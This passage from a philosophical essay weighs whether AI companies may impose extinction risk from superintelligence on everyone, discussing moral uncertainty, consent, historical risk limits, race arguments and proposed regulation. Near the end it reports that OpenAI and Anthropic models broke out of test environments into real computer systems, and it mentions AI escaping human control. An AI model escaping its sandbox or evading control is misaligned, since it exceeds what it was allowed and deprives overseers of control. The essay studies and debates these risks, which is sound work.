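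Growiec and Prettner quote two economists, Robson and Samuelson, who argue that evolution favours more aversion to shared risks than to equally large separate ones. For example, two tribes might each double in size every generation, before counting deaths. In one, a tenth of the children die each generation. In the other, there is a 10% chance each generation that the whole tribe dies, and otherwise everyone survives. After ten generations, both tribes have grown 357-fold *on average*, but the second has a 65% chance of having died out. The second tribe is in Cowen's game again, on better terms. The evolutionary argument may explain why we are averse to shared risks, but it doesn't show that we should be. The value of what would be lost after extinction is a separate reason for that aversion.

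The certain deaths are worse in some respects. They would leave seven billion people in mourning, while extinction would leave nobody to mourn. They would also be unfair, since some people would die so that others could benefit, whereas in the gamble everyone lives or dies together. An equivalence theorist might therefore prefer the gamble. But for anyone who gives the future much weight, these considerations are too small to make up for losing it.

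### When moral views disagree

How much weight the future deserves is uncertain. Suppose a government thinks the person-affecting view and the total view are equally likely to be right, and must choose between never, now and later. The risk of extinction is 10% now and 1% after fifty years. The next table uses the earlier values for the total view. For people now alive, it uses Bostrom's basic assumptions that 2.5% die each year of waiting and that success gives each survivor 1,400 years.

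| Option | Years of life per person now alive | The same, from 0 to 100 | Value on the total view | The same, from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 40 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Now | 1,260 | 100 | 90 | 91 |
| Later | 426 | 32 | 99 | 100 |

One popular method for deciding under moral uncertainty is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. For each option, we multiply its value on each moral view by the probability that the view is right, and add up the results. This treats uncertainty about morality like uncertainty about facts, but it requires a common unit of value across moral views, and the choice of unit determines which option comes out best here.

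Suppose a year of life counts the same on both views, and a good future would contain 10<sup>20</sup> of them. On the total view, waiting gains 9% of that future, or 9 × 10<sup>18</sup> years. On the person-affecting view, eight billion people each lose 834 years by waiting, a total of less than 7 × 10<sup>12</sup> years. The government should then wait if it gives the total view at least about a one-in-a-million chance of being right.

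Someone who holds a person-affecting view could fairly complain that this gives them no real say. The alternative is to score each view's best option 100 and its worst 0. If the government is equally confident in the two views, building now scores 95 and building later scores 66. It should then build now, as it should whenever it gives the person-affecting view more than a 12% chance of being right. Mogensen discusses a more sophisticated proposal by MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, which gives each view the same variance across the options and lowers the threshold to 11%.

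I don't think this is a good argument for launching. The result depends on including the option of never building, which comes last on both views. Without it, each view's top option would score 100 and the other would score 0, so the two would tie. A choice between now and later shouldn't depend on whether that last-place option is included.

Bostrom and Toby Ord have suggested imagining a moral parliament instead. Each view gets delegates in proportion to how likely it is to be right, and the delegates bargain, which makes it natural to look for a compromise. Suppose a five-year pause would cut the risk from 10% to 3%. People now alive would get about 1,203 years each, which scores 95. On the total view, the pause would be worth 97, which scores 98. Both sides would get nearly everything they wanted, so the delegates would probably agree to it. The parliament is only a metaphor until somebody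 specifies the rules of bargaining, and no such pause may be available. But the parliament is still a better way to think about this decision than asking which view has the bigger numbers.

Beckstead and Thomas raise a further problem for expected choiceworthiness. If we aggregate moral views by the standard rules of expected utility and give any weight to a reckless view, our own preferences have to be reckless too. We could avoid this by acting on whichever view seems most likely to be right and ignoring the others, but then someone who was 51% confident in the person-affecting view would give no weight to future generations.

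People can be unsure about how to treat risk as well as about what is valuable. Someone who gives equal weight to expected value and to Buchak's rule with *p*² would have a threshold of 24% in the original example, between the 33% and 18% that the two rules give separately. Mogensen observes that this sort of uncertainty favours only more caution. Some philosophers think we should be especially cautious when choosing for future people, but he knows of nobody who seriously thinks we should seek risks on their behalf.

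## Who may take such a risk on everyone's behalf?

Even if building superintelligence were a good bet for humanity, a company might not be entitled to make it, because it would be betting other people's lives. If you take your neighbour's savings without asking and put them into an excellent investment, you wrong your neighbour even if the investment pays off.

### Is there a right not to be endangered?

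Suppose a man finds a stranger asleep on a train. He points a ten-shot revolver, loaded with one bullet, at her head and pulls the trigger. The gun doesn't fire, and she never finds out. He hasn't hurt her, but most people would say he has wronged her.

People seem to have a right not to be endangered by others, as well as a right not to be killed by them. But the first right can't be absolute, because almost everything we do puts somebody in slight danger. If it ruled out every risk, nobody could light a bonfire or drive to work.

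The philosopher Robert Nozick considered letting people impose some risks as long as they compensate anyone they harm. After extinction, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. A company could instead pay people in advance. At $10 million a life, the US government figure that Charles Jones used, compensation for a 10% risk of death would be $1 million per person, or about $340 trillion for Americans alone. Anthropic couldn't come close to paying that, since its initial valuation was $1.5 trillion when it first sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*.

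The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes a more useful test. Roughly, we may expose someone to a risk if doing so is part of a fair social practice of risk-taking that works to their advantage. Bonfires and careful driving pass. Launching superintelligence could pass too, but only if the people at risk would share in the benefits and the arrangements were fair to them.

### Before the gamble and after it

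Contractualists, who ask what individuals could reasonably object to, disagree about when to look for objections to a risk. Those who take the *ex ante* approach compare people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome, while those who take the *ex post* approach compare the complaints people would have afterwards.

Suppose a vaccine would spare a million children a week of flu but kill one of them, and nobody can tell in advance which one. Contractualists who take the ex ante approach judge the vaccine by each child's prospects beforehand. Each child faces a one-in-a-million risk of death in exchange for avoiding a week of flu. Parents take bigger risks when they drive their children to the cinema, so the vaccine seems fine. Contractualists who take the ex post approach look at how each child ends up. One child has lost a whole life, and none of the others has gained more than a week of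 good health. Since contractualists don't add up small benefits to different people, the vaccine is wrong on this approach. Johann Frick defends the ex ante approach.

To apply these approaches to superintelligence, suppose that success would add 20 healthy years to the life of everyone who got the new treatments.

| Person | Years left without superintelligence | Years left after a success | Highest risk worth accepting | Average years left if the risk is 30% |
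|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85-year-old | 5 | 25 | 80% | 17.5 |
| 40-year-old | 40 | 60 | 33% | 42 |
| 10-year-old | 70 | 90 | 22% | 63 |
| 40-year-old who can't get the treatments | 40 | 40 | None | 28 |

If the risk is 10%, everyone who would get the treatments has better prospects with a launch than without one. At 30%, a launch means that the 10-year-old loses seven years on average and the person without access loses 12, while without a launch the 85-year-old loses 12.5. If we compare only years, the 85-year-old has the strongest complaint, though only just. But a complaint against someone who endangers you is usually stronger than one against someone who won't endanger others to help you, so the complaints against launching would outweigh the 85-year-old's.

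On the ex post approach, risking everyone's lives to build superintelligence is wrong if the main benefit is wealth, but not clearly wrong if it would cure ageing. A child who dies at ten has a far stronger complaint than anyone who would have been less rich without superintelligence. But people who die waiting for a cure also have a serious complaint, and if it would have given them another 1,400 years, as Bostrom assumes, they lose more than the child does.

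The approach is also less compelling here than in the vaccine case, where the vaccine is certain to kill one child for the sake of the others. A launch that kills either everyone or nobody doesn't sacrifice anyone for the rest.

### The patient and the surgeon

Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery leaves out who decides. His patient weighs the odds and chooses for himself, but an AI lab chooses for eight billion people, including many who are young and healthy and some who have already said no.

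If an unconscious patient will die within the hour, surgeons may operate without consent because they may assume that he would want to live. They may not assume this about a patient who is awake and can answer. Humanity can also answer, so nobody may assume that it consents to the risk from AI.

A defender of the comparison could say that superintelligence is a treatment that everyone has to take together or not at all. Several governments already give people a treatment like this by adding fluoride to drinking water, which protects their teeth, without getting each person's consent. But elected authorities make that decision in public, and they can reverse it. If a drug company had a compound that might cure ageing but had a 10% chance of killing everyone who drank it, nobody would let the company decide whether to put it in the water.

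People who are dying also have a claim, and if everyone had a veto, one cautious person could deny a cure to millions. But a claim to treatment does not normally include a right to endanger other people. Suppose a patient's only hope is an experimental therapy made from a live virus, and there is a 10% chance that the virus will escape and kill everyone in the city. His doctors should feel terrible about refusing him, but they should refuse unless the city agrees.

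### Driving to work

The blogger Nicholas Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, thinks it hypocritical to object to AI on the grounds that it endangers others. We might run somebody over on the way to work, or give a friend flu by chatting to her. A child playing outside might even catch a disease that goes on to wipe out humanity. If we may do these things, Decker argues, risking other people's deaths can't be wrong in itself. He adds that anyone who argues about the size of the risk has "acceded to consequentialism", the view that only results matter.

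The right not to be endangered can't be absolute, but it doesn't follow that only results matter. We ban drunk driving, although most drunk drivers get home without hurting anyone. Someone can support the ban because nobody has a right to put others in that much danger. People who believe in rights care about numbers, but also about other things, including who benefits from the risk and who makes the rules.

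Driving carries a far smaller risk than a launch does. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year, and there are roughly 1.5 billion vehicles, so the average vehicle causes one death every 1,250 years. A launch with a 10% risk of extinction has an expected death toll of 800 million, about a trillion times one vehicle's annual toll. Decker could reply that we should compare the launch with all the world's traffic, but its expected toll would still equal about 670 years of road deaths.

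The comparison with road transport is stronger on shared benefits. Nearly everyone benefits from road transport, if only through food delivered by lorry, and nearly everyone might benefit from a cure for cancer that AI helped to find. But drivers endanger one another about equally, whereas the few thousand people who build the most powerful AI put everyone else at risk, and hardly anyone else imposes a comparable risk on them.

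AI development compares worst with driving on public rules. Drivers need licences and insurance, the police can stop them, and voters can press for lower speed limits. A company that decides for itself how much risk is acceptable is like a driver who sets his own speed limit, and we wouldn't excuse that driver because he had calculated the odds carefully.

Decker also argues that extinction is nothing special, because we are all going to die anyway and extinction merely rearranges the deaths. The physicist Adrian Kent had already answered a similar argument in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*. He pointed out that if an industry killed an extra 10,000 people a year who had never agreed to the risk, nobody would have much sympathy if it said that these deaths were hardly noticeable among the natural ones.

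### Would people agree?

Decker believes that everyone now alive would accept some risk of death in exchange for immortality. Perhaps many would, but guessing that people would agree is different from getting their agreement, and the evidence we have doesn't suggest much enthusiasm.

*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) reports polls from 2023. In American polls by the AI Policy Institute, 82% of respondents preferred to slow down AI development and 8% preferred to speed it up. In a British poll, 74% thought the government should prevent AI from "reaching superhuman capabilities". Miotti's campaign group, ControlAI, commissioned the British poll, so we should be a little wary of its wording. But the American margin is so large that a fair amount of rewording probably wouldn't reverse it.

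Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a newer poll that is harder to interpret. In a survey of 3,008 registered American voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all the voters surveyed thought extinction likely and didn't put AI in their top two.

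Some of these voters may not care, but others may think that nothing can be done, or that extinction is centuries away. Others may not quite believe what they told the pollster. In any case, their silence isn't consent, because people can stop objecting to a risk without agreeing to it.

Neither these polls nor the survey by Coleman and colleagues measured how much risk of extinction people would accept in return for AI's benefits. Coleman and colleagues asked when preventing extinction should become society's highest priority. A good question about acceptable risk would have to specify the alternative. Someone might accept a 10% risk if cancer would otherwise never be cured, but refuse it if the cure would otherwise come ten years later.

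### Could a vote settle it?

A vote would be fairer than leaving the decision to a company. Everyone would share the same outcome, and majorities already make some decisions that put lives at risk, such as whether to go to war.

But the people with the most to lose might have no vote. In the example with 20 extra years, a 30% risk is worth taking for anyone who has less than about 47 years left and would get the treatments. If people voted purely out of self-interest, most adults would vote to launch, and most children would be worse off for it. An American vote would also leave out about 96% of the people at risk, who live in other countries and many of whom are poor. Bostrom argued that old, sick and poor people have the most to gain from speed, but the poor gain only if the treatments reach them, which they have little control over.

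Ordinary voting also relies on the losers being able to try again. A majority that votes to wait can change its mind next year, but nobody can reverse a vote to launch if everyone dies. This is a good reason to require more than a bare majority for launching, though not a conclusive one, because waiting is irreversible for the roughly 62 million people who die each year. Still, a mistaken delay leaves other people alive to correct it.

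The winning side would owe the losing side something. If the vote went for delay, the majority should spend heavily on ordinary medicine and make it easier for dying people to try experimental treatments. After a vote to launch, the cautious minority would be much harder to compensate. The majority could guarantee them a share of the benefits, and could let inspectors the minority trusts stop the launch if the risk turned out to be higher than claimed. Without such guarantees, the vote would show only that more people were willing to take the risk than not.

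Future people can't vote, and it is hard to say what they could complain about. If the launch goes well, they have no complaint. If it kills everyone, they never exist, and Elizabeth Finneron-Burns defends a contractualist view of extinction on which people who never exist have no complaints. But if AI left humanity alive under a permanent dictatorship, the people born into it would have a serious complaint.

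Decker adds that we can't imagine asking the people who would exist without superintelligence. He says they would refuse the gamble, but the slightest change in events would mean that different people were born instead. That is true, but a trustee doesn't need to know who the beneficiaries will be. Wales, for example, has a commissioner who speaks for future generations. Anyone who thinks the loss of the future is bad in itself could go further and want the risk to have a limit that living voters can't remove at will.

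### Three in a million

Scientists have tried to set such limits before. During the Second World War, physicists at Los Alamos worried that an atomic bomb might start a chain reaction in the air or the oceans that would end life on Earth. Emil Konopinski and two colleagues gave convincing reasons why it wouldn't, but wanted more work done because their argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. The first atomic explosion, the Trinity test, took place in July 1945.

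Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent couldn't see how anyone had calculated it. In 2000 he asked Hans Bethe, a key figure at Los Alamos, who thought the number far too large and suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head".

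The figure still suggests how much risk Compton thought the war could justify. The world then had about 2.3 billion people, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone meant about 7,000 expected deaths. The project was secret, and nobody asked the public whether they accepted this risk. Germany, the rival in the race for the bomb, had already surrendered by the time of the test.

The next well-known case was the particle collider at Brookhaven in New York. Some people feared that it might create a "killer strangelet", a speck of exotic matter that would turn everything it touched into more of itself until it had consumed the Earth. Physicists had good theoretical reasons to think this impossible. They also calculated upper limits on the risk, based on natural collisions not having destroyed the Moon or large numbers of stars. The most quoted limit was 2 in 100 million over the collider's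 ten-year life.

The team that worked this out said it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. Kent pointed out that their limit does not support this claim. At 2 in 100 million per decade, the chance of destroying the Earth over that period would be about 63%. Even for ten years, the limit allowed up to 120 expected deaths among the six billion people then alive, and Kent thought no government would have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 people. Another team's most cautious limit allowed up to 60,000 expected deaths. That team had described an earlier, weaker limit as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew the description after Kent criticised it.

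Kent's own proposal, from 2004, is much stricter. British rules for nuclear waste sites aimed to keep the risk of serious harm, typically to a handful of people living nearby, below one in a million a year. Kent reasoned that if a higher risk of killing about five people is unacceptable, the acceptable risk of killing everyone must be around a billion times smaller, or far below 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> a year. If humanity could otherwise last a billion years at its present size, extinction would mean the loss of about 10<sup>17</sup> lives, and the limit should be far below 1 in 10<sup>22</sup> a year.

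These numbers depend on how we read the rules. The rules limit the danger to each person near the site, and an extinction risk of one in a million a year would put each of us in no more danger than they allow. Kent gets a limit a billion times stricter by counting total expected deaths instead. Someone who takes the ex ante approach, which looks only at each person's prospects, should prefer the first reading, while someone who cares about the number of deaths, or about the future, has reason to prefer Kent's. Kent also partly accepts the objection that he leaves out the benefits of taking the risk. For superintelligence, those benefits could be vast.

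In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that the benefits of AI could justify the risk only if it were negligible, "e.g., under 0.001% per century". They reject the comparison with a new drug, because a drug's side effects are confined to those who take it.

| Proposed or implied limit | Risk of extinction | Expected deaths among eight billion people |
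|---|---|---|
| Compton, for the atomic bomb tests | 3 in a million, once | 24,000 |
| Limit that reassured many of the collider's supporters | 2 in 100 million over ten years | 160 |
| Hendrycks and co-authors, for AI | 1 in 100,000 a century | 80,000 a century |
| Kent, from the rules on nuclear waste | Far below 1 in 10<sup>15</sup> a year | Far below 1 in 100,000 a year |

The 0.001% limit for AI is less strict than it looks, since it would allow an average of 800 deaths a year, but it would be very hard to meet. In the earlier waiting model, the risk from AI took about 90 years to fall from 10% to 0.001%, and by then other dangers had cancelled out nearly all the benefit of waiting. So 0.001% is probably too low if background risk is as high as 0.1% a year and superintelligence would end that risk. It is more reasonable if the other dangers are small, or as a limit on what a private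 company may do without anyone's permission.

All these limits are far below the risk that some people who build AI expect. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade is over 30,000 times Compton's figure. The physicists at Los Alamos and Brookhaven also had strong arguments that the true risk was zero, and nobody has such an argument about superintelligence.

Kent's best advice was to agree on limits for acceptable risk well before any dangerous experiment, and to involve experts with no stake in whether it went ahead. Otherwise, he thought, scientists would treat risk analysis as a way to justify what they had already decided to do.

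### If we don't, someone else will

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 was partly a protest about who gets to decide whether to take this risk. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon considered the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure they were under, though he didn't call it fake. He said that private companies shouldn't make this decision alone, and that researchers who can see the danger carry on because they believe a competitor will move faster if they stop. Hubinger agreed with him about the danger, and added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

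Anthropic's defence is that it makes the race safer by taking part. In October 2026 a critic asked why anyone should trust the company. Dario Amodei replied that its strategy had always been a "race to the top", in which a company that builds AI responsibly raises the standard for others, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026). The more general argument is:

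1. If a careful company stops, less careful companies will build superintelligence anyway.
2. So the world is safer if the careful company gets there first.
3. So the careful company may take part, even though it endangers people who haven't consented.

If the premises are true, this is a serious argument. People who will face a gamble whatever happens would rather face a 10% risk than a 15% one, so they have reason to be glad the careful company is there.

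But the second step leaves out how joining affects the race. Suppose that if the careful company stays out, a rival will launch with a 12% risk. If the careful company joins, its own launch would carry a 10% risk, but the competition would make the rival hurry, raising the rival's risk to 16%. If each is equally likely to win, the overall risk is 13%, so joining increases it. In this example, joining reduces the risk only if the careful company's chance of winning is better than two in three. The Center for AI Safety's *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security* describes a similar "vicious cycle", in which companies loosen their safety commitments, AI development speeds up, and the faster race becomes a reason to loosen them further.

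Every competitor can also argue that the race would go on without it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives the example of Elon Musk, who it says joined the race because he believed this. The paper concludes that companies worried about catastrophe are stuck in a collective action problem that only coordination among all the relevant companies and governments can solve. A company that takes part only because others would do so anyway should therefore welcome a rule that stopped everyone at once.

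Anthropic's record on this is disputed. The Next Web reported in June 2026 that Anthropic had called for a coordinated pause across the industry. But Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, reports accusations by the Center for AI Safety that Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause on its own in February, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. A company can consistently refuse to pause alone while supporting a pause for everyone. The alleged lobbying would be harder to reconcile with the defence.

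The center made these charges in *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which it published on 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. According to the signatories, Anthropic warns that self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They call on people to reject the company's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good". By 24 November, more than 1,000 people had signed.

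The signatories disagree about how much risk is acceptable. They include Nate Soares, who wants a global ban on superintelligence, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants technology to advance as fast as possible. But they all object to one company deciding that its own power is good for everyone. Several prominent moral philosophers also signed, including Jeff McMahan and Peter Railton. So did the physicist Sheldon Glashow, who helped reassure the public about the Brookhaven collider in 1999. He could consistently accept a collider risk below 2 in 100 million and object to an AI risk that insiders put above 10%.

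Anthropic's share sale raised more than $81 billion. In McQue (2026), *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, critics say public ownership will test the company's promise to put safety before commercial success. By Kent's standard, Anthropic was already the wrong body to set the limit because it had a large stake in the answer, and its shareholders now have one too.

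### Who should have to prove what?

After Coxon resigned, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Other members of Congress have proposed requiring companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model.

Miotti makes a similar but stricter proposal. Companies' voluntary policies let them carry on until tests show that a system is dangerous, but Miotti would require them to get approval before building one, by showing that the risk of extinction was below a limit set by regulators. Nuclear regulators already work in roughly this way. The American goal is that a power station should add no more than 0.1% to its neighbours' existing risk of dying of cancer. If the same proportion applied to all causes of death, AI could add about eight in a million to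 each person's yearly risk of dying.

Miotti admits that nobody yet knows how to prove that such a system is safe, so for now his rule would amount to a ban on the most powerful AI. The ban would do real harm if people died because of the delay, but it is a fair consequence of not knowing whether these systems are safe. A company that wants to expose everyone to a danger should have to show that the danger is small, and it shouldn't benefit from nobody being able to measure it.

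To protect people, a regulator would have to approve the most dangerous training and testing before they begin, as well as the release of the model. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had broken out of test environments and got into real computer systems. If a superintelligence did the same, it could kill everyone before its makers applied to release it.

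Even then, an American regulator could give permission only on behalf of Americans. The other 96% of humanity would still be in the position of the woman on the train unless their governments had agreed to the rules.
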